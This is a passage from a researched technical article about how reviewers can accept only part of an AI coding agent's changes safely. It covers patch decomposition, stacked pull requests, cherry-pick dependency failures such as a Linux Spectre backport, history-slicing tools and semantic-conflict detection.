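1. **Propose.** A language-model agent reads the patch and the project, groups the changes by purpose and puts the groups in order. It can split a change further, for example when a new file contains several features.
2. **Apply.** Starting from the base version, RucTangle applies the groups one at a time.
3. **Check.** After each group, it checks whether pytest, a testing tool for Python, can find and load the project's tests.
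4. **Reorder.** If a check fails, RucTangle first tries a different order. This helps when a group needs a module that only a later group adds.
5. **Regroup.** If the failure remains, the agent gets the error message and revises the groups, up to two times.
6. **Merge.** If that fails too, RucTangle joins the group to the next one, and to further ones if necessary, until the result runs.

In the backend example, a plan that separates the dictionary edit from the default edit would fail at step 3, and reordering wouldn't help. The agent would then have to combine the two edits, or RucTangle would merge them.

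Jiang and colleagues compared RucTangle with four other methods on 131 patches from 100 Python projects. The typical patch changed seven files and added 350 lines. One method split each patch by file and another split it by hunk. The other two were Atomizer, which they adapted to Python, and Armchr, an open-source tool that combines dependency analysis with a language model.

| Method | Average pieces per patch | Patches in which every step ran | Tests that broke along the way |
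|---|---|---|---|
| Split by hunk | 29.7 | 62.6% | 32.4% |
| Split by file | 11.2 | 72.5% | 20.9% |
| Atomizer | 7.5 | 73.8% | 20.7% |
| Armchr | 6.5 | 79.4% | 16.4% |
| RucTangle | 8.6 | 100% | 1.7% |

The last column gives the average share of the full version's passing tests that went from passing to failing at some step before passing again. The third column excludes the patches that Atomizer and Armchr failed to reassemble, five for each tool.

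Step 6 guarantees RucTangle's 100% as long as the full version runs, because merging enough pieces always removes the failure. An undivided patch would also score 100%. It is more informative that RucTangle left only 0.8% of the patches whole and produced a median of eight pieces, more than Atomizer or Armchr. The 1.7% is also evidence of better divisions, since RucTangle doesn't check whether the tests pass.

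The results for hunks matter most to a reviewer because editors offer Keep and Undo for individual hunks. Jiang and colleagues ordered the hunks to respect the dependencies their analysis could find, but more than a third of the patches still had at least one step at which the tests wouldn't load. A reviewer who picks hunks without such an analysis could easily do worse.

The check is weak because it shows only that the tests load, which is roughly what a successful build shows in other languages. In the export example, RucTangle could apply A before B, and the check would pass even though every user could open every report.

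RucTangle also checks only the versions formed by adding the pieces one at a time, in order. A patch in eight pieces allows 256 selections, and RucTangle checks eight of them. For instance, it confirms that the first five pieces run together, but not that the project runs with the fifth and without the third. A reviewer who wants such a selection has to test it separately. Guo, Kwon and Song's ChgCutter builds a version for one selected group of related changes and picks the tests that the group affects. *Decomposing composite changes for code review and regression test* (2019) reports that ChgCutter divided 28 mixed changes with 95.7% accuracy.

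Jiang and colleagues also tested whether the divided history helps agents repair faults later. They collected 453 agent-written patches that had broken tests and asked other agents to repair them. Some of these agents received RucTangle's pieces and the result of `git bisect`, which finds the commit responsible for a failure by testing intermediate versions. This search works only if those versions run. With the pieces and the search result, the share of successful repairs rose from 26.9% to 31.3% for one model and from 30.8% to 36.0% for another. In smaller tests of four other models, two improved, one stayed the same and one did slightly worse. Since the agents received both the pieces and the location of the fault, the gain doesn't come from the division alone.

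In one of these repairs, an agent had wrongly deleted code that added line breaks to a help text. RucTangle isolated the deletion in one piece, but its generated message described the line breaks as "redundant". The repairing agent found the deleted code and repeatedly considered restoring it, but kept returning to the message and ran out of steps without changing anything. A human reviewer could make the same mistake and keep a harmful piece because its description sounds harmless.

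### Stacks of pull requests

RucTangle's steps are safe to accept only in order, starting from the first. A review tool can enforce this kind of order with a *stack* of pull requests, in which each pull request builds on the one below it and the lowest builds on the project's main branch. GitHub announced a public preview of stacks on 30 July 2026. According to GitHub's *About stacked pull requests*, each pull request shows only its own changes, so reviewers can read the layers separately. They have to merge from the bottom up, so merging a layer in the middle also merges everything below it. The layers above stay open, and GitHub adjusts them to the updated main branch.

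The changes in the export example could be stacked in the order F, D, B, A, C, E, from bottom to top, so that each change is above the changes it needs. The reviewer can accept nothing or stop after any layer, which gives seven possible versions, all of them closed subsets. A reviewer who rejects B can still accept F and D, but not A, C or E. The stack prevents the mistake that exposed the reports.

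The order can also block changes unnecessarily. If the agent had put F at the top, rejecting B would have blocked the tidier log messages too, although F doesn't depend on the other changes. This is because a stack puts all changes in a single order, with each layer depending on every layer below it. An unrelated change such as F should therefore go in its own pull request.

A reviewer who objects to a low layer can also ask for a revision instead of rejecting it. In GitHub's *Stack AI-generated code in pull requests*, the agent responds to a reviewer's comment by revising that layer and then carrying the change up through the layers above. In the export example, the agent could narrow the shared check in B to the report handlers. A, C and E would then depend on the revised check, and somebody would have to confirm that it still works for them.

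This only works if the layers are in the right order. GitHub's rule is that anything a layer depends on must be in the same layer or a lower one, but the user and the agent have to make sure of that themselves. If the agent had put the export handler (C) below the shared check (B), the reviewer could have merged C without B and released an unprotected handler. The tool would have allowed this because the reviewer was still merging from the bottom up.

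The order of work in GitHub's tutorial carries this risk. The tutorial suggests building user authentication in four layers, from the bottom up: the data model; the functions that create, read, update and delete records; the code that checks who is calling; and the tests. If a team merged only the first two layers, the functions would be in use without the code that checks callers, unless they contained checks of their own. The tests that could reveal the problem would also be missing. This order makes sense for building, because each layer uses the code below it, but it is unsafe for a team that might stop halfway. Such a team should put the access checks below the functions they protect and include each layer's tests in that layer.

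GitHub runs a project's automated checks on every layer of a stack. If those checks include the project's tests, this is a stronger check than RucTangle's, because the tests have to pass as well as load. It still covers only the versions along the stack and only the faults for which a test exists.

### What ordered changes cost

In *How Developers Use Relation Chains in Gerrit-Based Review Ecosystems*, Belhouchette, Chouchen and colleagues (2026) studied 29,580 chains of dependent changes in Gerrit, a code review tool. These chains, an older form of stack, came from 15 projects in the OpenStack, Wikimedia and ONAP communities. Changes in a chain took a median of 2.6 times as long to merge as single changes of similar size, and went through 1.5 times as many rounds of revision. Most chains were short, typically with only two changes.

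Waiting accounts for part of this. A change in the middle of a chain can't merge before the one below it, and it holds up the one above. In all three communities, middle changes had the longest median review times. When somebody abandons a lower change, the changes above it can't merge as they are. One reviewer in the study told a programmer that "as parent is abandoned, we cannot merge", and asked for the change to be moved to the main version of the project. Repeated testing adds to the delay, because revising a change low in the chain can mean retesting those above it. In OpenStack, which tests strictly, changes in a chain went through a median of ten or more automated checks, while the typical single change had none.

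Chains also change during review. In 33.5% of cases, a change had a different parent (the change directly below it) at the end of its review than at the beginning. The most common reason, in 40% of these cases, was that somebody had detached it from a parent still under review. Detaching a change is a form of partial acceptance, because the change may then merge without the one it was written on top of. This can be harmless if the change didn't depend on its parent, but the tool can't determine whether it did.

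The chains may not be causing the delay in these figures, because programmers may use them for more complicated work, which would take longer anyway. Belhouchette and colleagues describe most of the differences as small, and only the difference for changes of at least 1,000 lines as large. GitHub's stacks also automate some of the work that Gerrit users did by hand, such as moving the upper layers after a merge. But the waiting and the repeated tests remain, and agents can produce long stacks much faster than people can review them. A single pull request is simpler for a change of a few dozen lines that a reviewer will probably accept completely.

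### Whether smaller pieces help the reviewer

The reason to accept these drawbacks is that people should review small, focused changes better than large mixed ones. Controlled studies support this in part. Tao and Kim asked participants questions about code changes that were either whole or divided by the researchers' program. Those who saw the divided changes understood them significantly better in about the same time. Barnett, Bird and colleagues tested a tool at Microsoft that divides changes before review, and also found a positive link between division and understanding (*Helping developers help themselves*, 2015).

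Di Biase, Rastogi and Bacchelli ran a larger test of the idea in *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2019). They asked 28 professional developers and graduate students to review a restructuring and a new feature in a Java program, either together or as separate pull requests. Reviewers of the separated changes reported fewer problems that didn't exist. Fewer false alarms save time and keep good changes from being rejected, but this result doesn't show that reviewers found more real faults.

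Dividing a change can also make a fault easier to see. In one case that Tao and Kim examined, a programmer renamed a function's parameter but forgot to rename it in the line that used it, so the function silently ignored its input. The project's tests didn't catch the mistake. The program that divided the change had put the faulty lines in a small group, apart from the changes that the commit message described, where a reviewer would have had little else to look at.

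All these studies test how well people understand changes or find faults in them. They don't test whether reviewers choose combinations that work. Smaller pieces may even make it harder to choose a working combination, because a change and what it depends on can end up on different pages.

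## Finding what an accepted change needs

Before rejecting a change, a reviewer needs to know whether any accepted change relies on it. Programmers who maintain several versions of a program have the same problem. When somebody fixes a fault in the newest version, the maintainers copy the fix to older versions that many users still run. This is called *backporting*, and programmers often do it by cherry-picking the commit that contains the fix.

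### A security fix that brought the weakness back

In 2019, a cherry-picked fix left several older versions of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, with the vulnerability it was meant to remove (CVE-2019-15902).

The fix concerned *Spectre*, a family of weaknesses in processors. To save time, a processor guesses the outcome of a check and runs ahead. If the check is whether a position lies inside a table, the processor may briefly read memory beyond the table's end. It discards the result when the guess turns out to be wrong, but this leaves traces from which an attacker can work out secret data. In the message that accompanied the original fix, Chen, in *x86/ptrace*, explained that ordinary programs could choose the position in one of the kernel's tables. The fix made the position safe before the kernel used it. In simplified form:

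```
index = make_safe(index)
entry = table[index]
```

The first line replaces any position outside the table with zero, even while the processor is guessing. According to grsecurity's *Teardown of a Failed Linux LTS Spectre Fix*, the fix then went wrong in five steps:

1. Chen's commit had the two lines in the right order, but it produced a compiler warning. The second line also declares a new variable, and the warning was about a declaration that comes after other statements.
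2. Linus Torvalds, who leads the Linux project, noticed the warning and corrected the code properly while merging it into the main version. The correction was part of the merge, so it had no commit of its own, and nothing in the merge mentioned it.
3. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the older kernels, backported Chen's commit and so got the code without the correction.
4. To get rid of the warning, Kroah-Hartman swapped the two lines. The kernel now read the table first and made the position safe afterwards, when nothing used it any more.
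5. The altered commit spread to the other kernels under maintenance. It reached the 4.4, 4.9, 4.14, 4.19 and 5.2 series.

grsecurity sells a rival security product, but other sources support its account. On the Linux news site LWN, corbet (2019), in *grsecurity*, called it a good summary "if one looks past the advertising". NVD's *CVE-2019-15902 Detail* (2019), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, gives the same two causes: the practice of picking specific commits, and the swapped lines. Kroah-Hartman (2019), in *[PATCH 4.14 57/57] x86/ptrace*, admitted to having merged the fix incorrectly and restored the right order.

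Kroah-Hartman picked a commit that depended on a correction, but nobody picked the correction. The only visible sign was the compiler warning, and swapping the lines removed it. Ordinary tests would have passed, because the kernel returned the same results as before for every valid position. The same problem can arise when an agent makes a mistake in one commit and fixes it in the next. A reviewer who keeps only the first commit gets the mistake, and a quick edit that removes the resulting error message may hide the problem without solving it.

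### What Git checks when it copies a commit

Other missing dependencies cause an immediate failure. Li and colleagues describe a commit from the search engine Elasticsearch that changed a list of functions users' scripts may not call, so that people could add entries but not remove them. The commit looked complete because it contained both the feature and its test. But one line used a field, a named value belonging to an object, that an earlier commit had declared. If someone copied the commit without the earlier one, the program wouldn't compile.

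Git doesn't warn about this when it copies the commit. As *Analyzing and Evaluating the Behavior of Git Diff and Merge* (2025) explains, Git performs a cherry-pick as a *three-way merge*. It takes the state just before the chosen commit as a reference and compares two versions with it: the state after the commit and the version receiving the change. Where only one version differs from the reference, Git uses that version's text. Where both differ in the same place in different ways, it reports a conflict. Git compares only text, so it will insert a line that uses a missing field as long as the surrounding lines match.

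### How often something stays behind

Copying commits between versions is routine in large projects. Bunyakiati and Phipathananunth (2017), in *Cherry-Picking of Code Commits in Long-Running, Multi-release Software*, counted 7,150 cherry-picked commits in Hadoop, a system for processing large amounts of data, and several hundred each in Linux, Elasticsearch and the main implementation of Python. Developers copy tests, documentation and new features as well as urgent repairs, according to an analysis of 68,424 backports from ten GitHub projects that *An insight into the technical debt-fix trade off in software backporting* (2025) cites.

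*Benchmarking Automated Security Patch Backporting* (2026) examined a sample of 120 failed attempts by automatic tools at the harder cases. Of these failures, 39.2% occurred because the tool had not carried through a dependency elsewhere in the program. In 45.0%, the tool had failed to find the right place for the change or to construct a proper patch. In 8.3%, it used functions or types that the older version didn't have. In the other 6.7%, the same code meant something different in the older version, an error that compiling can't reveal. Success rates differ widely between tools. In a test with 45 fixes, the best tool, PortGPT, succeeded with 36 and the next best with 17.

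People also make such errors. Ray, Kim and colleagues divide them into five categories in *Detecting and Characterizing Semantic Inconsistencies in Ported Code*, and trace them to faulty adaptation of the copied code or to inconsistent updates. Backports can also be difficult to check against the original change because many don't link to it. In the ten projects covered by *Backports* (2022), 49.09% of backports didn't reference the original pull request.

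A maintainer could avoid most of these problems by taking every change from the newer version, but that can also bring in new faults. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared 21 branches from eight Linux distributions in *An Investigation of Patch Porting Practices of the Linux Kernel Ecosystem*. The branches that took as many changes as possible, as fast as possible, got many more new faults. Those that chose more carefully got fewer, but missed some repairs or received them late. Reviewers of an agent's work face a similar choice, and accepting everything is no safer if some of the changes are bad.

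### Three ways to trace a dependency

The simplest tracing method uses *line history*. For each line that a commit changes, and for a few lines around it, a tool such as git-deps finds the earlier commit that last changed that line. The newer commit then has a textual dependency on the older one. This works only between commits, because within a single diff each line appears only in its final form. If an agent delivers all its work as one commit, line history can link that commit to earlier ones but can't identify which of its hunks need each other.

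A second method links *definitions and uses*. The tool lists the names that each change defines, such as functions, fields and types, and finds the other changes that use them. Funaki, Hayashi and Saeki (2019) use this method in *The Impact of Systematic Edits in History Slicing* to look for what they call build dependencies. One change has a build dependency on another if no version containing the first can be built without the second. The method would have found the missing field in the Elasticsearch case.

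The third method relies on *past co-change*. If programmers have usually changed two files in the same commit, a new change to only one of them may be incomplete. The method can reveal links that appear nowhere in the code, for example between a function and the manual page that describes it. It doesn't work when the agent has just created one of the files, because that file has no commit history.

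All three methods can report dependencies that don't matter. Funaki and colleagues give an example from Apache Commons Collections, a Java library. One commit added the word "final" to declarations in 82 files. In 14 of those files it changed lines that other commits had written, so anyone who needed this commit for a single file also had to take 14 other commits. When the researchers treated each file of such bulk edits separately, the sets of required changes shrank by an average of 13.3% to 57.2%, depending on the stretch of history. One set fell from 123 changes to 61. An agent that reformats a project while adding a feature creates the same unnecessary dependencies, which is a good reason to keep formatting in its own commit.

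The methods also miss real needs. Researchers can measure this by taking fixes that programmers had to complete later and checking whether a tool could have pointed from the first patch to the place that needed the second. In the Eclipse JDT core, Eclipse SWT and Mozilla projects, between 22% and 33% of bug numbers appeared in more than one revision, which suggests that the first attempt was often incomplete. The reasons included forgotten copies of the same fix, mishandled conditions and unfinished restructuring. In these projects and a fourth, Equinox p2, between 16% and 46% of the later patches changed code that had no direct structural link, such as a function call, to the first patch. Searching for similar code would have found few of the later patches, because only 7% to 17% resembled the first. Looking for code that had changed together in the past gave many false alarms, and all the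 methods together still missed some locations.

### CSlicer: starting from what has to work

CSlicer, the tool by Li and colleagues, starts from a set of tests instead of a commit. The user chooses tests that describe what has to work, and CSlicer looks for the commits those tests need. It handles Java projects stored in Git.

The result is a *semantics-preserving slice*. Take a base version, a series of commits that leads from it to a final version, and a set of tests that the final version passes. A slice is any selection of these commits, in their original order, that meets three conditions when someone applies it to the base version:

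- The result is valid program text.
- All its names and types fit together, so it compiles.
- It passes all the chosen tests.

The complete series always meets these conditions, so the aim is to find a shorter selection. Li and colleagues illustrate this with five commits to a small program. The last commit, C5, adds a function *h*, and the test checks that *h* returns −1.

| Commit | What it does | Does C5 need it? |
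|---|---|---|
| C1 | Adds a comment above an existing function, *g* | Yes, because Git uses this line to find the place for C5 |
| C2 | Changes the function *f* from *x* + 1 to *x* − 1 | Yes, because *h* calls *f* |
| C3 | Makes *g* return the value of a new field, *y* | No, because *h* uses neither *g* nor *y* |
| C4 | Adds the field *x* | Yes, because *h* uses *x* and won't compile without it |
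| C5 | Adds *h*, which returns *f*(*x*) | This is the commit to be moved |

*x* is zero by default, so *f*(*x*) is 1 before C2 and −1 after it. Without C2, the program would compile but give the wrong answer. Leaving out C1 would cause a conflict over a comment that has no effect on the program.

CSlicer finds the four commits as follows:

1. It runs the tests once on the final version and records which functions and fields they use. Here these are *h* and *f*.
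2. It adds everything that this code refers to, directly or through other code, even if the tests never run it. This brings in *x* and the classes that contain the two functions.
3. It goes through the commits from newest to oldest and splits each into *atomic changes*, which insert, delete or update one class, field or function. It keeps insertions and updates of anything from step 1, but only insertions of what step 2 added. It also keeps changes that affect which version of a function the program calls.
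4. It turns the selected changes back into commits. If a commit also contains unwanted changes, CSlicer adds a new commit that reverses them. Finally, it adds the commits that Git needs in order to place the text, such as C1.

Li and colleagues prove, for a simplified form of Java, that the selection compiles and passes the tests. But it is often longer than necessary, because step 3 keeps every change to code that the tests run, even changes that don't affect the results.

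A second phase, *minimisation*, shortens the selection. CSlicer first drops commits that match a list of usually harmless patterns, such as changes to log messages, and runs the tests. If they fail, it puts those commits back. Then it tries subsets of the remaining commits, smallest first, skipping those that would cause a textual conflict. It stops at the first subset that passes the tests.

In one trial, Li and colleagues used 58 tests to extract a feature from 267 Hadoop commits. CSlicer selected 91 commits, 65 for behaviour or compiling and 26 only for the text. In the Elasticsearch project, it selected 17 of 51 commits, but the researchers found by hand that four were enough. It selected most of the other 13 because the tests also ran other code, such as logging functions. Minimisation addresses this problem, and in ten examples with short selections it reduced the total from 41 commits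 to 19. The whole procedure took an average of 143.7 seconds for these examples. *Delta debugging*, an older method that repeatedly removes groups of changes and reruns the tests, took more than 2,331 seconds and failed to finish three of the ten within two hours.

*Precise Semantic History Slicing through Dynamic Delta Refinement*, by Li, Zhu and colleagues, describes another tool, which uses the result of each test run to choose which changes to try removing next. It records facts about the running program, for example that a certain field equals 2, and checks which of them no longer hold after it removes a change. If the tests still pass, the removed change and others connected with the same facts probably don't matter, so the tool tries removing those other changes first. Its selections were about 46% more accurate than CSlicer's. The researchers also warn that adding a change to a working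 selection can make its tests fail, so a reviewer who has found everything the export needs and then adds an unrelated change such as F has to test again.

### What the tools find in the export example

Suppose the reporting application is written in Java and the agent made each of its six changes in a separate commit. Line history finds none of the dependencies listed earlier, because A deletes lines from the old handlers, B and C add new code elsewhere, and no two of these changes touch the same lines. Line history might also report a false dependency if F tidies a log message next to where C adds the export handler.

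Linking definitions to uses shows that E needs C, but it probably misses that C needs D. C's export handler mentions the new column only inside a database query, which most such tools treat as ordinary text. A plain search for the column's name would find it in both C and D. No search for names connects A or C with B, because A removes three calls to the old permission check, the shared check in B has a different name, and the export handler mentions neither check.

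CSlicer may do better at first. If the tests in E send their requests through the whole application, the shared check runs before the export handler, so CSlicer records it in step 1 and keeps B. Minimisation then removes B. The tests log in as an administrator, whom the check never refuses, so they pass without it, just as the Elasticsearch tests passed without the changes to log messages.

The minimised selection would therefore leave the export open to every user. It still counts as a slice, because a slice only has to pass the chosen tests. If there were also a test checking that the application refuses an ordinary user's export request, minimisation would have to keep B. Until such a test exists, the longer selection from the first phase is more useful to a reviewer, who can check what each extra commit does for the export.

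### What leaves no trace

Some needs are hard for any of these tools to find:

- A program may look up a setting by a name such as "export.limit". If the reviewer rejects the change that defines the setting, the program still builds and may silently use a default value.
- Programs can choose code while they run, for example by putting together the name of a class from several pieces of text and then loading it. CSlicer ignores changes of this kind because they are rare, and none of its case studies contained one.
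- One change may move a task into the background while another allows for the delay. Without the second, the tests may pass on one run and fail on the next, whereas CSlicer assumes that a test always gives the same result.
- Many needs involve files that aren't program code. CSlicer doesn't analyse these and uses their newest versions unless the user objects. Applied to an agent's work, this would bring in settings that the reviewer had rejected.

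Absent code is the hardest to trace, because it has no history, defines no name and never runs. If an accepted change deleted something, the diff at least shows the deleted lines, and a reviewer can check what replaces them in the accepted version. In A's case nothing does, because B is no longer there.

The diff for C offers no such starting point, but the reviewer can compare the new export handler with similar code. All three handlers in the base version begin by checking permission, and the export handler doesn't. The reviewer has to use the base version for this comparison, because A removes the other checks in the full version, making all four handlers look alike.

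Language models can link changes by purpose, so they may be able to connect a removed check with its replacement. HARPOON, the tool in *Beyond a Single Commit* (2026), uses a model to work out which commits belong to the same security fix. It first collects commits that may belong together, for instance because they changed the same parts of the program. It then gives the model their descriptions and diffs in chronological order, along with a description of the vulnerability. The model confirms the commits that belong to the fix and rules out those that, for example, only changed printed output. The model can't add a commit that the first step missed. In a review of six changes, a tool could skip that step and show the model all of them.

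### How reviewers notice missing files

In *Breaking the Alphabet*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) surveyed 1,355 developers from 182 open-source projects about reviewing changes that span several files. They found that 21.8% had difficulty checking that a change was complete. One developer complained that "there are missing files that should have been in the PR" (pull request). Others mentioned missing tests and related code that should also have been changed. Tracking dependencies between files was a problem for 28.5%, and 37.7% had trouble judging the overall effect of a change.

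GitHub and similar tools make this harder by sorting files alphabetically by default, which can put a function far from its tests or from the code that calls it. Only 10.2% of the developers who rated this order considered it the best. When Rahman and colleagues surveyed developers about what order they would prefer, the most frequent answer was to follow the dependencies between files. A file's position also affects what reviewers find. In an earlier experiment cited in the survey, 106 developers were 64% less likely to notice a fault in the last file than in the first.

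These answers are developers' descriptions of their own habits, and the survey wasn't about agents. Omissions should be somewhat easier to notice when a reviewer accepts only part of an agent's work. In an ordinary review, the missing file may not exist yet, so the reviewer has to imagine it. In partial acceptance, much of what could be missing is in the rejected changes, which the tool still has. With five accepted changes and one rejected, the reviewer has only five pairs to consider, and can ask whether each accepted change would still be right without the rejected one.

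Ten accepted and ten rejected changes make 100 pairs to check, and some dependencies involve more than two changes. It makes sense to start with accepted changes that delete code or handle permissions, money or stored data, because a missed dependency there does the most damage.

### Asking the agent to declare what each change needs

The agent has information that the reviewer lacks, such as why the export handler has no permission check. A user can ask it to list, for every change, what that change relies on. For the export example, the most important entries might look like this:

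| Change | Needs | Assumes | Removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B; without it, any user can open the three old reports | A permission check has run before each handler starts | Three permission checks, which B replaces |
| C | B; without it, any user can export reports. D; without it, the export fails | The user has permission, and the database has the new column | Nothing |
| E | C; without it, the tests fail | The user is an administrator, so the tests don't cover refused requests | Nothing |

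A full declaration would also give the version the agent tested and any side effects, such as the new column in the development database. It should include any pairs of changes that must not be combined, and any pairs in which either change would meet the same need.

With such a list, a reviewer who is about to reject B can look for it in the second column and find A and C. The short explanation after each need, such as "Without it, any user can export reports", gives the reviewer a claim to test. If the agent wrote only that C needs B, the reviewer would have to trust it. Asking for a specific consequence also discourages an agent from declaring that every change needs every other, which would be safe but would force the reviewer to accept all the changes or none.

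Programmers already use simpler declarations. In Linux, a *fixes tag* in a commit's message names the commit that introduced the fault. Li and colleagues found that this tag, and another that proposes a commit for older kernels, do much to get repairs to those kernels promptly. They also found that a substantial share of repairs have neither tag. Bunyakiati and Phipathananunth proposed hashtags that also specify which versions of an external library a commit concerns. In the web server Jetty, they found a commit whose dependence on a particular version of Java was recorded only in a comment.

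Declarations are more reliable when a tool writes them. In the long-term versions of the Linux kernel, 99.3% of commits refer to the original commit they came from, and the maintainers use a script that supports this. By comparison, nearly half of the backports in the ten projects had no link. But the script copies a fact that Git already has, so it can't add information that nobody recorded, such as Torvalds's correction to the code during the merge in the Spectre case.

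An agent's declaration depends on its judgement, which may be unreliable. The generated message that wrongly called line breaks "redundant" misled the agent that read it, and the lists of assumptions in Wu's tests were unreliable. In both cases, a model was describing finished code. An agent that keeps its list while it works has more information, but it can still miss an assumption if it never considered an alternative. For example, if it had copied the form of the export handler from another project, it might not have noticed that it was leaving out a permission check.

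A declaration can list a need that isn't real or leave out one that is, and the two mistakes call for different checks. The reviewer can test a listed need by removing the other change and trying out the stated consequence. A failure confirms the need, but a success proves little if the tests don't cover that consequence. If the agent left a need out, the reviewer has nothing to test, and the entry "needs nothing" looks the same whether or not it is true. For those entries, the reviewer can go back to the deleted lines and the comparison with similar code. A second agent can also help by making its own list from the accepted version and the rejected changes, without seeing the first agent's list. Any need that appears in only one list deserves a closer look.

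## Testing the version that will be used

Tracing can miss a dependency, so somebody also has to run the accepted version. The agent's passing test run doesn't cover it, because that run was on the full version. The basic procedure has five steps:

1. Start from a fresh copy of the base version, since the agent's working folder may contain leftovers that let a broken version pass.
2. Apply the accepted changes and nothing else.
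3. Build the program.
4. Run the whole test suite. The rejected code may have supported something far from the agent's task, so the tests for that task aren't enough.
5. If a test fails, run it on the base version and the full version as well, to find out whether the failure is new.

If the reviewer changes a decision afterwards, the run is out of date and the procedure starts again.

*Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (Subramanian, Xu and Karthik, 2026) describes four successive checks for code from several agents: the text combines, the program builds, it passes its tests, and it meets its specification. Passing one check doesn't guarantee passing the next. The paper measures only the first. Among 715 pairs of pull requests, 167 had a textual conflict, and in 79 of those the two pull requests had changed entirely different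 files. This can happen because Git compares everything that changed on the two branches since they separated, which may include more than the pull requests list. A reviewer therefore can't tell from the file lists whether two pull requests will merge cleanly. Running the merge check is easier than guessing, since it took a median of 0.02 seconds in a related set of merges.

### Why a passing run can mislead

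Some tests pass because they share an assumption with the full version, as E's administrator tests do. Programmers also replace parts of a program with stand-ins to make tests faster or more predictable. If a test for the export used a stand-in for the shared permission check, it would pass whether or not the real check existed.

Other tests disappear when the change they came with is rejected. Suppose B had included a test that logs in as an ordinary user and checks for a refusal. A reviewer who rejected B would probably reject its test too, and so lose the only one that could reveal the fault.

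Agents' tests are often worth keeping. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) planted 1,962 small faults in code that agents had changed. The tests the agents had added caught 68.1% of these faults, and the older tests in the same files caught 45.6%. A reviewer can run the tests from a rejected change on the accepted version without adding them to the project. Some will fail only because the feature they test is gone. Any other failure may point to a requirement that the accepted version no longer meets.

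Often no test covers the missing behaviour. Goel and colleagues measured this by removing agents' changes one block at a time and rerunning the tests, as if a reviewer had rejected a single hunk and tested the rest. They used 6,728 successful patches for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 Python tasks from real projects. On average, 11% of a patch's code blocks could each be removed without making a test fail. For most of these blocks, a language model wrote small programs that called the changed code, and the researchers ran them with and without the block. In 89% of cases the behaviour differed, for example because the program now raised an error on a similar input. Not every difference is a fault, but a reviewer relying on the tests would have missed them all.

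This experiment used the benchmark's own tests, which are used to determine whether an agent has solved the task. An ordinary reviewer has only the project's tests and the agent's. When Goel and colleagues used only those to decide which blocks to remove from a patch, just 46% of the removed blocks were also unnecessary for passing the benchmark's tests. After the removals, 11% of the patches no longer solved their task. The researchers had tested each removal separately, so some of these failures may have come from blocks that were harmless to remove individually but not together.

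### Semantic conflicts

Programmers who merge their work have a similar problem. Two people change the same program independently, Git combines the text without reporting a conflict, and the merged program builds but behaves incorrectly. This is called a *semantic conflict*. *Detecting Semantic Conflicts with Unit Tests* (Da Silva, Borba and colleagues, 2023) uses a 1989 definition by Horwitz and colleagues, in which two sets of changes conflict if each is supposed to satisfy a specification and the merged program doesn't satisfy both specifications.

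Few projects have written specifications, so researchers usually look for *interference*, which they can define by comparing what the versions compute. Take any value that the program stores, and call it V<sub>base</sub>, V<sub>left</sub>, V<sub>right</sub> or V<sub>merged</sub> after running the base version, the first person's version, the second person's version or the merged version from the same starting point. According to Lira, Borba and colleagues (2025), in *RefFilter*, the two people's changes interfere if any of these conditions holds:

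- V<sub>base</sub>, V<sub>left</sub> and V<sub>right</sub> are all different, so both people changed the value, in different ways.
- V<sub>left</sub> differs from both V<sub>base</sub> and V<sub>merged</sub>, or V<sub>right</sub> does. One person's change to the value has not survived the merge.
- V<sub>base</sub>, V<sub>left</sub> and V<sub>right</sub> are equal, but V<sub>merged</sub> is different. Neither person changed the value, and merging their work did.

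Da Silva and colleagues illustrate the last condition with an example based on a merge in the Java library jsoup. A function called `cleanText` removes repeated words, comments and extra spaces from a text. It removes extra spaces twice, through one direct call and one call inside the function that removes repeated words. Two programmers notice the duplication, and each deletes a different call. Each version still works because one call remains, but the merged version has neither, so extra spaces stay in the text. A test that cleans "the the&nbsp;&nbsp;dog", with two spaces before "dog", passes on the base version and on both programmers' versions but fails on the merged one.

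Merging and partial acceptance involve the same four versions, but a different one is untested:

| Version | Merging two people's work | Accepting part of an agent's work |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Tested | Often tested |
| Base with one set of changes | Tested by the first person | The accepted version: untested, and about to be used |
| Base with the other set | Tested by the second person | The rejected changes alone: usually untested, and nobody needs it |
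| Base with both sets | Untested, and about to be used | The full version: tested by the agent |

A reviewer who accepts part of an agent's work takes it out of a combination the agent has tested, whereas a merge combines parts that people have tested only separately. Partial acceptance usually goes wrong because a change has lost something it needs, while merging usually goes wrong because two changes interfere with each other. Both problems cause unexpected differences between versions, so some of the tools for merges may also help with partial acceptance.

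### How well tools detect interference

SAM, the tool by Da Silva and colleagues, writes tests automatically. It builds all four versions of a merge and gives the two people's versions to programs that generate tests for Java code. It runs each generated test three times on every version and discards those with inconsistent results. It then reports interference in either of two cases:

- A test passes on one person's version but fails on both the base and merged versions, or the other way round. The test captures something that person changed, and the change has been lost.
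- A test passes on the base version and on both people's versions but fails on the merged one, as in the `cleanText` example.

In 85 pairs of changes from 31 Java projects, SAM found nine of 28 real cases and raised three false alarms. Many of the generated tests either never reached the right situation or didn't check the value that was wrong.

A language model can write the tests instead. In *Detecção de Conflitos Semânticos com Testes Gerados por LLM*, Barbosa, Borba and Da Silva (2025) added Code Llama 70B to a version of the same tool. Over eight runs, it found five of 29 real cases, including one that the other test generators had missed, and raised no false alarms. But the runs took about 132 hours in total, and on average no more than 12% of the generated tests compiled. Current models are far stronger than Code Llama, so they may well do better.

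*Static analysis* examines code without running it. *Detecting Semantic Conflicts using Static Analysis* (Santos de Jesus, Bonifácio and Borba, 2023) presents a tool that marks each changed line of the merged program with the person who changed it. The tool reports interference if a value flows from one person's line to the other's, if values from both reach the same later line, if one person's line overwrites what the other's stored, or if one person's line decides whether the other's runs. In one example, a programmer adds a step that removes repeated words inside an "if" block, while another narrows the block's condition, so the new step runs less often than its author intended.

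This method finds more interference than generated tests, but it also raises many more false alarms. On 75 cases that both studies covered, it found 60% of the real interference, compared with 14% for the generated tests. However, 45% of its warnings were right, compared with 80% for the tests. Of the static tool's 26 false alarms in the whole sample, 14 came from *refactoring* (restructuring code without changing what it does).

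RefFilter, the tool by Lira and colleagues, removes such warnings. It uses two programs that recognise refactorings and drops a warning if one of the two people contributed only refactorings to it. The table compares the methods.

| Method | Cases examined | Real interference found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated tests (SAM) | 85 | 9 of 28 | 3 |
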